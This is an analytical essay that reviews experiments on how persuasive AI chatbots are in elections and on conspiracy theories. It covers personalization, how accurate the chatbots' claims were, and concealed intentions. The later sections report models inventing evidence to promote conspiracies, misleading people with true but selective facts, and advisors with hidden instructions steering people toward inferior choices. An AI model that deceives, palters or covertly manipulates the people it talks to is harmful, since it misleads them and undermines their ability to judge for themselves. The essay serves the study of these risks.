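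The best-known evidence that personalization makes chatbots more persuasive is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people took part in short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time. Compared with human opponents, it raised the odds of greater agreement after the debate by 81% (95% interval 26% to 161%). Without the information, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over humans.

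This is weaker evidence for personalization than it looks, because Salvi and colleagues measured each version of GPT-4 against humans. One version had a clear advantage over humans and the other had an unclear one, but that doesn't establish that the two versions differed from each other, especially when the intervals are this wide.

Other experiments found less benefit from personalization. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) had GPT-4 argue with Americans about immigration and school education, and messages customized to a person's traits and beliefs did little better than a generic one. Simon (2026) writes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that personalizing to attitudes and demographics "did not do very much" in the large British study by Hackenburg and others. Personalizing with more intimate data might work better. *Sensed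 but Not Told* (2026) reports that people rated a chatbot as more persuasive when it secretly adapted to their physiological signals, and that disclosing the adaptation reduced the advantage, but the study covered only 96 dialogues.

The voter chatbots personalized mostly by responding to what people had written about an issue. This was the kind of personalization associated with persuasion in the US. It also overlaps with using facts. If someone worries about hospital waiting times, a chatbot that responds to the worry will probably offer facts about waiting times. If it persuades them, the cause could be the facts, the personalization or both.

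### The Polish test

In Poland, Lin and colleagues told the chatbot not to personalize its messages to about a quarter of participants, though it could still use facts. The chatbot tailored its replies less, as intended, but it also showed less empathy, built less rapport and told fewer stories.

Without personalization, the persuasion effect was 1.58 points smaller than the standard prompt's 9.94, with a 95% interval from 6.05 points smaller to 2.88 points larger. That left an effect of about 8.4 points (roughly 5.3 to 11.4), so the chatbots clearly did not need personalization to persuade people. Personalization may still have helped a good deal, because the interval includes a loss of up to 61% of the standard effect, about as much as the ban on facts removed in Canada.

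In a direct comparison of the two bans in the Polish experiment, the ban on facts reduced persuasion by more than the ban on personalization did, even though the size of each reduction is uncertain. People who met the non-personalized chatbots ended up 8.4 points apart, compared with 2.2 points for those who met the no-facts chatbots. The difference is 6.2 points, with an interval of about 2.3 to 10.0 based on the published standard errors.

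The results for stated votes are similar. The table shows the effect of each candidate's chatbot compared with the rival's, in points for the preference score and percentage points for votes.

| Outcome in Poland | Effect with the standard prompt | Change without personalization (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate preference score | 9.94 | −1.58 (−6.05 to 2.88) |
| Trzaskowski, first round | 9.48 | −1.81 (−8.32 to 4.71) |
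| Nawrocki, first round | 6.25 | +0.41 (−5.35 to 6.17) |
| Trzaskowski, runoff | 11.37 | −0.79 (−7.39 to 5.81) |
| Nawrocki, runoff | 13.25 | −3.37 (−10.31 to 3.56) |

One result suggests that personalization did matter. Under the standard prompt, Trzaskowski's supporters became 4.40 points more likely to vote after talking to his chatbot than after talking to Nawrocki's. The ban on personalization reduced this difference by 5.20 points (0.97 to 9.43), more than the whole effect. But the non-specific prompt, which left most of the personalization in place, reduced it by 5.98 points. Among Nawrocki's supporters, the ban on personalization increased the equivalent effect by 4.46 points, though that could be chance. The standard prompt's effect on Trzaskowski's supporters was probably high by chance.

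Personalization may have mattered more to some voters. The ban on personalization reduced the persuasion effect by about 6 points for people who started one standard deviation closer to Nawrocki than average, but increased it by about 3 points for people equally far toward Trzaskowski. This difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

The ban probably left one form of personalization in place, because participants had already chosen the issue that mattered most to them. The third referee asked the researchers to discuss assigning issues at random instead, noting that people may hold firmer opinions on their top priorities. People might have been easier to persuade on an issue they had thought about less, or harder to persuade because they cared less about it. None of the candidate experiments tested this.

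### Psychological pressure

Simon defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. People also use "manipulation" for psychological pressure, such as frightening or bullying someone into agreement. Because a chatbot can deceive people without pressuring them, and vice versa, evidence about one kind of manipulation is of little use in judging the other.

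Pressure is a poor explanation for the results, because the chatbots rarely used it. They perhaps came closest in the US, where the researchers told the models to discourage the opposing candidate's supporters from voting, but this had no detectable effect. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot became 0.41 points more likely to vote (−0.41 to 1.24), and Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot became 0.23 points more likely (−0.74 to 1.21). Lack of room on the scale can't explain this, since people who were nearly certain to vote could have become much less certain.

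### How accurate the chatbots' claims were

Deception is a more serious possibility. Lin and colleagues measured it in the US experiment by having a Perplexity model with web access score the chatbots' statements from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). A statement that Harris supported Medicare for All scored 25, because she had dropped the policy by 2024. A description of Trump waving off Secret Service agents and raising his fist after he was attacked scored 80.

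In one of two checks of the method, the researchers had a Perplexity model rate 207 online articles that three professional fact-checkers had already rated. The model's scores correlated at 0.79 with the fact-checkers' average rating, while the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62. The model scored a true article above one that was not fully true 97% of the time when the fact-checkers agreed on a verdict and 79% of the time when they disagreed.

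Second, the researchers showed 80 of the chatbots' statements, with the model's verdicts, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. The average rater agreed with every verdict, though not strongly (4.37 on a six-point scale). This makes it less likely that the model was simply biased against one party.

Both checks have weaknesses. The first used news articles instead of chatbot messages and a different Perplexity model from the one that scored the American conversations. In the second, people saw the verdict before judging it, which may have encouraged them to agree with it.

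A low score also doesn't always mean that a chatbot said something false. One message praising Harris's transparency and ethical leadership scored 0, with the explanation that it was subjective and heavily biased. The story of Diana Reyes, whose son used a school voucher, scored 20 partly because the message left out criticisms of voucher programs. The second referee had anticipated this problem and asked whether praise for Trump's handling of COVID would count as a factual claim or an opinion.

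Subject to that caution, the two American chatbots differed greatly in accuracy. The published regression implies that the pro-Harris chatbot averaged about 88 in its first reply and the pro-Trump one about 53. By the last reply, the averages were about 92 and 83. The researchers also had 12 other models write opening replies to 400 of the participants and found a similar gap. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots supporting the right-wing candidates, Poilievre and Nawrocki, were also less accurate than those supporting their opponents.

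These less accurate chatbots were about as persuasive as their rivals. Lin and colleagues also found no link between accuracy and persuasion across conversations.

Lin et al. did not randomly assign accuracy. The chatbots argued for different politicians, so differences in the candidates' appeal could hide whether inaccuracy made the arguments more or less persuasive. The first referee suggested deliberately adding or removing misinformation, which would have answered the question much better. In the British study, the persuasive, information-heavy arguments also tended to be less accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*.

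### Models with permission to lie

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came closer to the experiment the referee wanted. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

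In the first study, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. Ordinary GPT-4o had nearly the same effects in the second study, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. When arguing for the theories, GPT-4o made false claims 27% of the time without its safeguards and 23% of the time with them.

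Participants did not seem to hold the falsehoods against the chatbot. In both studies, they rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it argued for the theory than against it. One participant's belief that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the claims.

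In the third study, GPT-4o was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. False claims in favour of the theories fell to 6%, and the increase in belief from arguments for them fell to 4.6 points. Arguments against the theories were still almost as persuasive, lowering belief by 11.0 points.

Costello and colleagues attribute the truthful model's weaker promotion largely to refusals. In 15% of these conversations it did not argue for the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. Their figures suggest, though, that refusals were the smaller part of the 7.3-point drop in persuasive effect. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of ordinary GPT-4o's, a loss of about 4.3 points, evidently because its arguments were less convincing without false claims.

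This comparison is between separate studies, so chance differences between the samples could have contributed. But arguing against the theories had a similar effect in all three studies, so those differences are unlikely to be the main explanation.

In a fourth study, the researchers used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. The table covers conversations in which the researchers told the model to promote the theory.

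| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | Claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead. Among the other three, Claude made the fewest false claims and had the largest effect, so making more false claims doesn't necessarily make a model more persuasive. But the models differ in many other ways.

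Honesty would probably make a campaign chatbot lose less of its persuasiveness than GPT-4o did here. Most of the conspiracy theories were false, so the best evidence was against them. A chatbot promoting a major candidate can usually find facts in the candidate's favour.

### Misleading people with true facts

Even the truthful version of GPT-4o raised belief in theories that were mostly false. Costello and colleagues suggest it did so by "paltering", or using true statements to create a false impression. A model can do this by emphasizing suggestive facts, omitting context or placing two true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion.

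In the first two studies, chatbots promoting conspiracy theories still raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, almost as much as the overall averages. This is only a correlation, and the more accurate conversations may have been about more plausible theories. Still, it suggests that checking individual claims can miss much of the deception.

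In a milder example from the voter experiments, one chatbot told an American that Trump had promised to protect Social Security and Medicare. The statement scored 75 and, in the Perplexity model's assessment, left out his earlier openness to cuts and his past budgets proposing lower Medicare spending. According to a comment carried by AIhub, "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

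Voters expect a candidate's representative to select favourable facts, as is normal in political campaigning. They have less reason to expect this from an AI that researchers have described as neutral. Under Simon's definition, a one-sided case from such a chatbot lies somewhere between persuasion and manipulation, because participants could inspect the reasons it gave but might not have known to look for those it left out.

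### Concealed intentions

Hiding the chatbot's purpose might have made it more persuasive, but the evidence on this is mixed. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken the effect, while removing facts did. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), however, reports that warning people before the conversation offers some protection.

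People may be especially vulnerable when they go to an AI for advice. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisors about financial or emotional decisions. Some of the advisors had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and some of those also used established influence tactics. Both kinds made the odds that people would prefer the inferior option roughly five to eight times as high. The advisors were therefore very effective even without the tactics, and most participants still described them as helpful.

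Costello and colleagues found that people with more trust in AI changed their beliefs further in whichever direction the chatbot argued. In an exploratory analysis of the Canadian voter experiment, trust in AI was also the most important predictor of a larger persuasion effect. Some participants may have relied on the chatbot's apparent authority as well as its arguments.

A concealed purpose doesn't guarantee influence, though, as Kalla (2026) shows in a November field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

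Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The two treatments differed in much more than concealment, so this doesn't mean that openness makes an AI more persuasive. The open conversation was about the policy from the start, whereas people using a chatbot for everyday tasks may seldom have mentioned it. Even when they did, they probably wanted help with something else, which left the chatbot less room to make a sustained case. The open conversation also came at the end of the experiment, so its effect had less time to fade. A fairer test would give both groups the same arguments, at the same length and time, and vary only whether people knew the chatbot's purpose.

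Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli makes a similar argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), citing a 2026 campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to text messages from AI chatbots. The voter experiments avoided this obstacle by recruiting willing participants and having them discuss the election.
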